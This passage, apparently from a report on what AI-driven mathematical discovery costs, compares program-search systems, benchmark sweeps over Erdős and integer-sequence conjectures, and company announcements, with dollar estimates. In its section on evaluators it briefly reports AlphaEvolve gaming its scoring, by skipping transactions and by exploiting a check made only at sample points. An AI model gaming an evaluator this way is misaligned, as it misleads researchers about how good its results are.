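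Gideoni and colleagues set equal budgets in dollars instead. On nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, they gave $20 each to ShinkaEvolve, to independent sampling, and to a simple sequential method that shows the model a random selection of its earlier working programs. All three used Gemini 2.5 models. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the sequential method did so on six. Here are four of the nine, all with higher scores better:

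| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

None of the three $20 methods came close to AlphaEvolve's result on the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central one without overlapping, so some records still need a larger budget or more expert help. The simple methods took 1 to 3 hours per problem, compared with about 10 for ShinkaEvolve. But the team could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and single runs are unreliable.

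Xing and colleagues tested small models and found a clearer benefit from revision. They used between 8 and 512 calls, either to draw one batch of independent samples or to revise over several generations, each starting from the best program so far. Each revision prompt included only one earlier program, so a call took nearly the same compute either way. With 128 calls to an 8-billion-parameter model, revision added 0.12 to the score on the circle problem, on the same scale where 1 is the best published result. On a problem about spacing points evenly, revision still added 0.115 for a larger model after 512 calls, but the gain for the smaller one had shrunk to 0.016.

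The most careful comparison of revision with a full evolutionary database uses programming contest problems, not mathematics. In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested each method on 40 problems with a budget of 600,000 tokens per problem, or about $4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They counted every call, including those that produced no program.

| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
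|---|---|---|
| Short, separate lines of revision | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve, which restarts from the best program | 41 | 1,542 |
| Independent sampling | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve (the team's own version) | 27 | 1,402 |

Independent sampling tested the most programs but never revised any. ShinkaEvolve revised its programs, but its long prompts left money for only 27. Even with twice the tokens, ShinkaEvolve scored about 100 points below FlashEvolve. Revision's lead over sampling was less certain on other benchmarks and with other models, and ShinkaEvolve's designers might have tuned it better for this budget. Beck and colleagues found something similar in mathematics. On the circle problem, keeping only the best program beat both repeated sampling and training with the same number of samples. On a problem about sums and differences of sets, however, all their methods did about equally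 well.

Revision therefore seems worthwhile when a good program can be improved many times over, as on the Heilbronn problem. Its advantage is small when a strong model can write a near-optimal program in one attempt. There is much less evidence that islands, novelty filters and large databases are worthwhile. ThetaEvolve does report that a larger database helped once a run had generated more than about 20,000 programs, but most of the equal-cost tests stopped far short of that.

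### When evaluation costs more than generation

Evaluation was about 1% of the cost in the ShinkaEvolve example, but its share depends as much on the model as on the evaluator. If a candidate costs 8 cents to generate and a processor core costs 4 cents an hour, evaluation costs more than generation once it takes longer than two hours. With ThetaEvolve's smallest model, a candidate costs about 0.005 cents to generate, so evaluation costs more after about five seconds.

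Time can limit a search before money does. A 1,000-second evaluation costs about a cent on one core, but the next generation of programs has to wait for it. Wang and colleagues say that the evaluator often becomes the bottleneck for this reason. Beck and colleagues, however, found that generating programs took most of the time when each program had 20 seconds to run. More processors shorten the wait but leave total processor time unchanged. In Georgiev and colleagues' setup, where every evaluation has a fixed time limit, processor time grows in proportion to the number of model calls.

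AlphaEvolve needs few enough candidates that its developers consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours evaluating each one, for example by training a small AI model to see whether a proposed change helps. At the $2.18 per TPU-hour that Google DeepMind used for AlphaProof, 100 hours would cost $218 per candidate, or $218,000 for a thousand candidates. The language model would cost very little by comparison, so paying for the strongest one available would make sense if it reduced the number of candidates.

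Developers reduce this compute by testing in stages. Suppose a full evaluation takes an hour and a one-minute test rules out 90% of candidates. A thousand candidates then need about 117 hours instead of 1,000. The short test may also reject programs that would have done well in the full one. ThetaEvolve uses an even quicker check, skipping evaluation when the model has returned a program unchanged.

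### Which problems the method can reach

The loop works only if a slightly better program gets a higher score than a slightly worse one. Georgiev and colleagues faced this difficulty when searching for an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. The natural score is the number of touching cylinders, but then two cylinders that nearly touch score no better than two that are far apart. A score based on the distances between them worked better and faster. Most theorems have no such measure of partial success.

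The score must also be hard to cheat. Besides the scheduling program that skipped 297 transactions, Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit an evaluator that checked a condition only at sample points, although the condition had to hold everywhere. A search that tries thousands of programs and keeps the highest-scoring one is very good at finding such gaps. Someone then has to fix the evaluator and may have to pay for another run.

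How people state the problem can matter more than how the system searches. AlphaEvolve had improved the bound for an uncertainty inequality in Fourier analysis from 0.3523 to 0.3521 (lower is better). ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached the same value for $20. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to let programs search a wider class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482 for another $20. A hint can have a similar effect. AlphaEvolve found much better Nikodym sets after Georgiev and colleagues told it what size was possible, but not how to achieve it.

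Even with a perfect evaluator, program search can't prove that its best construction is optimal. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve was best at finding constructions within reach of known ideas that nobody had taken the time to find. They do not recommend it for problems that need a deep new insight.

General-purpose models have no such restriction. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists many Erdős problems that OpenAI's general models, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Pro, have resolved since AlphaEvolve appeared. Nobody has run these models and systems like AlphaEvolve on the same problems with the same budget, so we don't know which finds constructions more cheaply. A general coding agent can also write a program, run an evaluator and revise the program, much like the simple methods that did well in the equal-cost tests.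 It may replace the database and the rules for choosing parents, but it would still need the evaluator.

Improving the agent may raise scores more than changing the search does. Xu and colleagues cite a project in which a stronger model spent about eight days rewriting a programming agent. On ten contest problems, with a cap of $5 per problem, the rewritten agent scored 1,790 and the original scored 1,536. Xu and colleagues' best simple method scored 1,566 under a similar cap. The $5 excludes the cost of the rewriting, which, like the cost of training a prover, is spread over all the problems the agent works on.

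## Sweeps over fixed lists of open problems

When a company announces that its model has proved an old conjecture, outsiders rarely learn how many other problems the model failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". A sweep shows how many problems were attempted, because a team fixes a list of open problems in advance, runs the same system on all of them under the same budget cap, and reports every result. The team can't drop hard problems afterwards or give promising ones extra money. Dividing the total bill by the number of problems resolved gives the soundest available estimate of what a new theorem costs.

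In the Eureka runs, the prover solved 94% of the problems, but Ganguly and colleagues still spent 42% of the money on runs that did not produce an accepted proof. On open problems, nearly all the money goes to failed runs. Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organization that tests AI models, have run the main sweeps over open problems. The cost per resolution implied by their results ranges from a little over $100 to more than $10,000, mostly because some lists are much harder than others.

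### AlphaProof Nexus

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, some of them famous and others nearly forgotten. In early 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues took every Erdős statement in Formal Conjectures, a public collection of open problems written in Lean. There were 353. They attempted them with AlphaProof Nexus, which has four versions:

- The basic agent runs independent copies of a simple loop in parallel. As in h1, the model (here Gemini 3.1 Pro) works on a Lean file over a series of conversations.
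- The basic agent with AlphaProof can also send unproved steps to that prover, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure.
- The evolutionary agent works without AlphaProof, but its copies share their unfinished proofs. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks these proofs, and the copies favor the highest-ranked ones when choosing where to continue.
- The full agent combines AlphaProof with the shared, ranked proofs.

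The team chose the full agent for the sweep because it had done best on competition problems. They stopped a search if it had found no proof after 3,000 conversations. The agent solved nine of the 353 statements, at a few hundred dollars each.

That price covers only the successes. Tsoukalas and colleagues warn that finding out which problems were tractable "was itself a significant computational investment", but they don't say how large it was. A rough calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose each of the nine successes cost $300:

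| Assumed cost of each failure | Total for 353 statements | Cost per solved statement |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $37,100 | $4,100 |
| $300 | $105,900 | $11,800 |
| $1,000 | $346,700 | $38,500 |

The failed searches ran to the 3,000-conversation limit and the successful ones stopped early, so the average failure probably cost at least as much as the average success. The $11,800 estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. If AlphaProof's own computing, which the table leaves out, cost about $60 for each of the 353 statements, it added about $2,400 to the cost of each solved statement.

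The cost per solved problem also depends on what counts as solved. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements belong to seven numbered Erdős problems, because the collection lists parts and variants separately. They consider four of the seven unambiguously resolved. A fifth, number 741, is marked as solved on the website that catalogs the problems, although its wording needed interpretation. The other two remain open. At $300 per search, each of the five solved problems would cost about $21,200.

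Faulty problem statements can also increase the compute used. The agent first solved two of the problems under a reading of "density" that the team then decided was wrong. The team corrected the Lean statements and ran the agent again, and it solved the corrected versions too.

After the sweep, the team tried the other versions on the nine solved statements. The basic agent solved all nine. Compared with the basic agent, the full agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder statements, numbers 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on most of the others. One part of number 741 cost less than $25 on average with every version. When the basic agent used either of two smaller, cheaper Gemini models, it solved none of the nine.

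This comparison is less favorable to the basic agent than it looks, because the full agent had already solved all nine statements. The basic agent might have solved some of the other 344, but nobody ran it on them. The costs also exclude unsuccessful searches, and Moalla and colleagues followed the same convention when they reran six of the problems with h1.

### Integer sequences at $50 and $200

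Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran the full agent on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a reference work on number sequences and their known or conjectured properties. The agent proved 44 that passed a manual review. The team told Epoch AI that it estimated the cost per solved conjecture at about $10 on average and up to $50 for the hardest few. Again, these figures exclude failures.

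In August 2026, *OEIS Open* turned the same 492 conjectures into a public benchmark. Its agent is a plain loop with a command line, a text editor and a tool that shows the remaining budget. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a cap of $50. The average cost of a success was $6 to $10, much like DeepMind's. The last column below adds the failures and assumes that each one used its full $50, as most probably did:

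| Model | Conjectures resolved | Average cost of a success | Cost per resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | $10 | $127 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | $6 | $148 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | $9 | $186 |

GPT-5.5 had the cheapest successes, but Opus 4.8 had the lowest cost per resolution because it failed less often.

On a random sample of 100 of the conjectures, *OEIS Open* raised the cap to $200. The share resolved ranged from 29% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 44% for Claude Fable 5. If each of Fable 5's 56 failures used the full $200, the failures alone would cost $11,200, or about $255 per resolution. The paper projects that the best models would resolve about 216 of the full 492 with a $200 cap, compared with the 147 that Opus 4.8 resolved with a $50 cap. Some of that increase comes from the newer model rather than the larger budget. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which ran at both caps, gained only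 about seven percentage points.

Within each run, a tenfold increase in spending raised the share resolved by roughly ten percentage points. This pattern gives a price for one more resolution. Raising a cap of *B* dollars by one dollar costs an extra dollar for every problem still unsolved, and it increases the share resolved by 0.1/(*B* × ln 10). Dividing the first by the second gives

price of one more resolution ≈ 23 × *B* × share still unsolved.

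That is about $800 at a $50 cap with 70% unsolved, and about $2,600 at a $200 cap with 56% unsolved. Both are far above the average cost per resolution, because the average includes many conjectures that the models settled for a few dollars.

*OEIS Open* also tested two additions to the agent: an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers and a more complex harness that could delegate work and keep long-term notes. Neither changed the share of problems resolved. This agrees with the h1 results, in which a simple loop usually did as well as a more elaborate one.

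The conjectures are open problems, but few people may have worked on them. Gemini picked 500 from a pool of 2,649, with instructions to avoid famous problems and prefer good candidates for automated proof. Eight were later removed for technical reasons. Zhi-Wei Sun, a prolific mathematician, proposed 37% of the final list. For 47% of the conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references.

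Some results still took substantial work. Proving a congruence that Peter Bala had conjectured in 2023 cost $130, and a $56 run refuted a 2013 conjecture by Sun with a counterexample at *n* = 550,172. A $3 "proof" that a sequence matched one in a published figure did not settle the conjecture, because the Lean file defined the second sequence as a copy of the first. *OEIS Open* did not check all the statements for such errors, so some of its cheapest resolutions may not resolve the original conjectures. A recheck with a second proof checker lowered the count for Opus 4.8 from 147 to 144. It rejected submissions to five conjectures with defective Lean files and accepted two proofs that the first checker had lacked the resources to finish checking.

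### FrontierMath Erdős

For a harder list, Epoch AI turned to Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős problems website. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the site listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved. Bloom selected 68 conjectures that seemed especially interesting and difficult. Each had to be hard enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber by August 2026.

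Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models could prove or disprove a conjecture, and they had no internet access. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, for $218 and $247. The other four models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1) resolved none.

GPT-6 Astra's 66 failures, at $300 each, and two successes cost $20,265 in total, or about $10,000 per resolution. This estimate is imprecise because two successes are consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%. On a long list of similar problems, the cost per resolution could be as low as $3,000 or as high as $80,000. The cost also depends heavily on the cap, since the same run would have resolved nothing with a cap of $200.

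A billing problem accidentally showed what a larger cap would have achieved. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so the harness charged the model at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half the real ones. Attempts that stopped at a recorded cost of $300 had therefore actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by counting only resolutions that cost $300 or less at the real prices. GPT-6 Astra resolved a third conjecture beyond that limit, at a real cost of $405.

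Including the extra spending, the run cost about $37,000, or roughly $12,400 for each of the three resolutions. The third resolution added about $17,000 to the total, nearly all of it spent on longer failed attempts at other problems. The model was given the wrong remaining budget throughout, so it might have paced its work differently under a true cap of $550.

### Repeated attempts at the same problems

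Epoch AI then tried GPT-6 Astra on the same list with larger budgets and different settings. These attempts followed no fixed plan, so they don't count toward the benchmark score. Together with the first run, they brought the total to five conjectures for over $220,000, an average of over $44,000 each. The table lists every success. A graph here is a network of points joined by edges.

| Erdős problem | Subject | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
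|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 74 | Coloring graphs that are almost two-colorable | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
| 126 | Primes that divide the sums of pairs of numbers | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs with many edges | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many edges a graph can have without containing a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |

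The 14 successful attempts cost $4,566, about 2% of the total spending. Most of the rest was spent on conjectures that the model never resolved, including 56 that it attempted a total of 172 times.

GPT-6 Astra resolved problem 74 in all six attempts. The cheapest took 5 hours and cost $47, while the most expensive took 19 hours and cost almost six times as much. The six attempts averaged $159, so the cheapest alone would badly understate the usual cost. A cap of $100 per attempt would have raised the cost per success to $266, including failures, because only two of the six would have finished. For problem 126, a cap of $150 would have stopped all four attempts before they found a proof.

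Some of the variation came from the model finding different arguments. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. The two disproofs of problem 1 seem to be essentially the same, although one cost more than three times as much as the other.

A short proof was not necessarily cheap to find. The new proof of problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, is "surprisingly short and elegant" in the paper's words, but it cost $363 and appeared in only one of three attempts. The proof of problem 571, which Bloom considers the most difficult of the five, cost $617. The most expensive success was a disproof of problem 1, which Erdős first considered in 1931.

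A score of zero out of 68 is consistent with a success rate of up to about 4%, so the benchmark scores alone don't establish that GPT-6 Astra is better than the other four models. The repeated attempts provide much stronger evidence of a difference, at least on problems 74 and 126. GPT-6 Astra resolved both problems in all ten attempts, and each of the other models failed at both.

By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026), a web page that tracks the list. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release, which contained results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had tried, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). At least 12 of the 17 were conjectures that GPT-6 Astra had failed to resolve by September. We can't calculate a cost per resolution from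 these results, because nobody knows how much everyone who tried the list spent.

### Problems that a program can check

Epoch AI has a separate list, FrontierMath: Open Problems, that doesn't require Lean proofs. It had 50 problems when Adamczewski and Bloom described it. Each problem requires finding something like a graph, a polynomial or an algorithm, and comes with a program that checks the answer. As in program search, this works only when a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Most open problems require a general proof, so they can't be posed this way.

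Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives the budget in tokens instead of dollars, with one million output tokens per run and four runs per problem. At GPT-6 Astra's list price, the output for one run would cost up to $50, so four runs on each of 50 problems would cost up to $10,000, plus input costs. The same number of tokens from Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost about a quarter as much. A token cap therefore allows more spending on an expensive model, whereas a dollar cap would limit that model to fewer tokens.

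The first solution came from GPT-5.4 Pro, working with Kevin Barreto and Liam Price. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, could then solve the problem at least some of the time in Epoch AI's own harness. The problem was in the lowest of the list's four tiers of importance, "Moderately Interesting", which still requires that a problem be at least ten years old and that at least two independent teams have worked on it.

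Epoch AI removes problems from the benchmark once someone solves them and does not publish percentage scores for models, so outsiders can't calculate a cost per resolution as they can for the Lean lists. Epoch AI also roughly estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the required form. At 40%, each resolution would cost about 1.7 times as much as on a list where every problem had a solution, even if the model did equally well on the solvable ones. Lean lists mostly avoid this extra cost because a model can resolve a false conjecture by disproving it.

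The programs that check solutions also require human work. Epoch AI says its main cost in creating the list was paying mathematicians to write the problems and the programs. In July 2026, it removed two problems because their programs might have missed correct solutions.

### Missing theory and the choice of list

A sweep in Lean measures the combined cost of finding an argument and formalizing it. Formalizing can cost much more when Mathlib lacks the theory that the argument needs. An OpenAI model's resolution of the unit distance problem, another famous question from Erdős, filled 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the paper could cite. If a model found a correct proof of that kind in a $300 attempt, the money would almost certainly run out before the proof was formalized, and the sweep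 would record a failure.

Nobody knows how many of the failures on FrontierMath Erdős were like this. Adamczewski and Bloom say that the scores may substantially underestimate the models' mathematical ability. If so, $10,000 overstates the cost of finding a solution without formalizing it. The Eureka results in graduate probability also suggest this, since nearly all the failures involved objects that Mathlib does not define. Sweeps also leave out problems that are hard to state in Lean. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that their 353 statements favor problems suited to formalization, and that their successes were concentrated in fields where Mathlib is mature.

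The choice of list can affect the cost per resolved problem more than the choice of model. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of the integer-sequence sample with a $200 cap and none of Bloom's 68 conjectures with a $300 cap. GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 43% of the integer-sequence sample and none of Bloom's conjectures. Gemini had picked the sequence conjectures partly because they looked suitable for automated proof, while Bloom looked for difficult ones. The cost per resolution on one list is a poor guide to the cost on the other, and neither list is a random sample of open problems in mathematics.

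Lists also change as problems are solved. Bloom chose from problems that were still open after more than a year of attempts with AI, so many of the easier ones had already been solved. Problems among the 68 are now being solved too. Epoch AI plans to compare future models only on problems that were unsolved when each model's training data ended, since a model might otherwise have learned the answer. If the easiest problems are solved first, the remaining ones will be harder, and the cost per resolution could rise even as models improve.

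## Single announced results and their bills

Most of the famous results by AI in mathematics come from company announcements. Some of the announced problems are far more important than any that a sweep has resolved, and one announcement gives token counts for an effort that used thousands of agents. But companies choose what to announce. In January 2026, Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, called the bias against disclosing failures one of the biggest distortions in estimates of how often AI tools succeed. Companies have little incentive to report that a model made no progress on a problem, and reports of failure spread less widely than reports of success. Tao praised a project by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that recorded failures too. From its records, he put the success rate on Erdős problems at one or two percent. At that rate, each announced proof would represent 50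 to 100 attempts.

### The unit distance problem

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved a 1946 conjecture of Erdős about the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a suitably scaled square grid, the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

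OpenAI used a general-purpose model, without special training in mathematics or a harness for searching through proof strategies. The company was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems that included this problem. The announcement doesn't give the size of the collection or the results on the other problems. It also omits the successful run's token count, running time and dollar cost, so the run's cost can't be estimated from it. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper, and the announcement doesn't give the cost of that work either.

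After confirming the proof, OpenAI ran its models on the problem again with different amounts of compute and published a chart of their success rates. The chart can help estimate how much compute it would take to find the proof again, but it leaves out the compute OpenAI used on the other problems in the collection.

### Ten problems for $2,000

On August 1, OpenAI reported that a then-unreleased internal version of GPT-6 Astra had produced results on ten long-standing problems. The results included a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns how much information about a group survives in a related algebraic object, and new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000, or $200 per problem. OpenAI's wording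 refers to all ten problems together, although the blogger Willison (2026) reports the figure as less than $2,000 for each.

Astra had no public price at the time, so OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra's list prices are 1.7 to 2 times Sol's launch prices, depending on the type of token. At Astra's prices, the same tokens would cost about $3,300 to $4,000, or no more than $400 per problem.

The $2,000 leaves out the later work, in which people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. The announcement doesn't mention failed attempts, but Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a social media post by Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, saying that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success and had not spent much on any one problem. Brown didn't say how many.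 If OpenAI tried 100 problems and spent $200 on each, the ten results cost $2,000 each with failures included. If it tried 1,000 at the same price, they cost $20,000 each.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, soon gave the ten problems to Claude Fable, one of his company's models, with a generic prompt and no internet access. It solved five within a day. Alpöge had the advantage of starting from a list that another model had just solved, so he used no compute to find out which problems were within reach. His test suggests that OpenAI's new model was not essential for about half of the results. OpenAI did not report how an older model performed on the same problems, which would have shown how much the new one contributed.

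Some of the proofs also cost less because they built on earlier human research. One of the ten results is about quantum games, in which two players who can't communicate answer a referee's questions. It shows that their chance of winning many copies of a game at once falls exponentially with the number of copies. Henry Yuen, who spent a couple of years on the subject in graduate school, had proved a weaker, polynomial version in 2016. He writes that the AI's proof starts where his paper left off and adds techniques from other fields. A month before the announcement, he tried GPT-5.5 on the same problem, and it made little progress.

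### 372 problems out of about 4,000

OpenAI's October release comes closest of these announcements to a sweep, because the company disclosed roughly how many problems it tried. It contained 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 attempted. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Most took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026).

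ChatGPT Pro is sold by subscription, so three hours of its compute has no list price. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result used 1 million to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. Over three hours, the low end averages 93 tokens per second, which one copy of a model could plausibly produce. The high end would take about 20 copies working in parallel. If the compute was a single stream of text, the cost was probably near the bottom of the range.

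These estimates cover only the successes. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million on the 4,000 problems. The cost per result then depends on which results count. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. They also report that 42% come with a complete proof in Lean.

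| Results counted | Number | Cost of each at $100 per attempt | Cost of each at $1,000 per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problems with a result | 372 | $1,075 | $10,750 |
| Problems OpenAI claims to have fully solved | about 234 | $1,700 | $17,000 |
| Problems with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | $2,600 | $26,000 |

Counting manuscripts instead of problems would lower the cost to between $550 and $5,500 each, since many problems have more than one manuscript.

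OpenAI's failures may well have cost more than its successes. In the sweep of integer sequences, a failed attempt typically cost five to eight times as much as a successful one. If each of OpenAI's failures cost five times as much as a success, the cost per problem with a result would rise to between $5,000 and $50,000. OpenAI's three-hour average covers only the results, not the 3,600 or so problems without one, so it can't show whether failures cost more.

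By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the released proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems, though they consider repairs on this scale normal for research mathematics. Three withdrawals out of 372 hardly change the average cost, but the estimates above exclude the large amount of expert time needed to check hundreds of manuscripts.

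### Navier–Stokes and 10,000 agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that such a flow can break down. The proof constructs a vortex that shrinks and speeds up under a smooth external force, while its total energy stays finite.

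OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is the most detailed disclosure from any large effort so far. On September 1, the company began running an internal model, more capable than GPT-6 Astra, on all the open Millennium Prize Problems and a few others. It divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and check the proof in Lean.

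While resolving Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens. The model had no public price, but at GPT-6 Astra's rate of $50 per million output tokens, the cost is

130,000 million tokens × $50 per million = $6.5 million.

The reported figures are consistent with one another. If 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, each would have produced

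130 billion ÷ (10,000 × 88 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 41 tokens per second,

a believable speed for a large model. The real speed was probably higher, because OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes partway through. If all 10,000 worked only for the last 38 hours, the rate was about 95 tokens per second, which is still believable.

On average, each agent would have produced 13 million output tokens, worth $650, and sent one message for every 48,000 tokens. Leech and colleagues estimate that one October result took 1 million to 20 million tokens, so the Navier–Stokes effort used as many tokens as 6,500 to 130,000 October attempts. At the October prices above, including failures, $6.5 million would have paid for results on between 600 and 6,000 problems, if OpenAI had enough similar problems.

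OpenAI's executives told reporters that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at the company, put the computing cost at several million dollars. Both figures are consistent with the $6.5 million estimate but too vague to confirm it, and it is unclear whether they refer to OpenAI's own costs or to what a customer would pay.

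A customer's bill could be well above or below $6.5 million. OpenAI reported only output tokens, and agents that read long conversations and one another's messages also use a lot of input. In the Eureka runs, the model's reasoning accounted for half the cost, and the same split here would bring the total to about $13 million. But CloudZero reports that OpenAI charges half the standard rates for its Batch and Flex services, which would reduce the output cost to $3.25 million. A model stronger than GPT-6 Astra might also cost more.

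A figure of $15 million also circulates. It comes from Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, who applied the same $50 rate to the 300 billion output tokens that the agents used on all the problems:

| Work | Output tokens | Cost at $50 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 130 billion | $6.5 million |
| All other problems | 170 billion | $8.5 million |
| Total | 300 billion | $15 million |

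The $15 million therefore overstates the cost of the Navier–Stokes run, but it better reflects what OpenAI had to spend to get a Millennium Prize Problem solved, since the company didn't know at the start which one its agents would solve. The $8.5 million doesn't cover full attempts at the other Millennium problems, because OpenAI took agents off them once Navier–Stokes looked promising.

That decision followed an unexpected success on an easier problem. The Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and showed that these equations can break down too, even without an external force. OpenAI didn't publish a token count for this result. At 41 to 95 tokens per second each, 100 agents would have produced 0.7 to 1.7 billion tokens in that time, worth about $37,000 to $86,000. The Euler result was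 perhaps a hundred times cheaper than the Navier–Stokes one, and OpenAI used it to decide where to direct the rest of its compute.

People made several of the important choices. OpenAI's researchers assigned the four official versions of the problem, two requiring a proof and two a disproof, to separate groups of agents. They gave the agents the Euler solution, encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and used Codex, the company's coding agent, to pass the best ideas between groups. The group that found the proof had received ideas this way. In Metz's *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compares the team to a bumblebee carrying pollen between the groups.

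OpenAI launched the effort after hearing a rumor that two Millennium problems had been solved. Such a rumor, even if inaccurate, can raise the estimated chance of success enough to justify spending millions. This one turned out to concern Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had worked on related questions for most of a year with models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. They had actually solved a version of the Euler problem with an external force. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

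Both teams relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine. By 2023, the two had shown how to build a singularity by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows, but their method needed an irregular external force. The remaining step was to make the force smooth. The $6.5 million paid for that step, not for solving the Navier–Stokes problem from scratch.

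A single success is also weak evidence of how much compute the problem required. OpenAI doesn't give the sizes of the other groups that worked on Navier–Stokes, or say how far they got. A group of 1,000 agents might have found the same proof a few days later, or a second group of 10,000 might have failed.

### The zeta function and the Riemann hypothesis

The October release contained one result that the three-hour average does not cover. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how far the count of primes can differ from its predicted value. The Riemann hypothesis states that every zero with real part between 0 and 1 has real part exactly 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edge of that region. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has real part above 7/8, in a 199-page paper with a Lean version.

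OpenAI says that its standard procedure did not produce this proof. Leech and colleagues infer that the proof used far more than three hours of compute, which seems likely, but they have no figure. The release's average cost therefore leaves out one of its most important results. If OpenAI had spent $1 million on this proof, including that amount would raise the average over the 372 problems by about $2,700.

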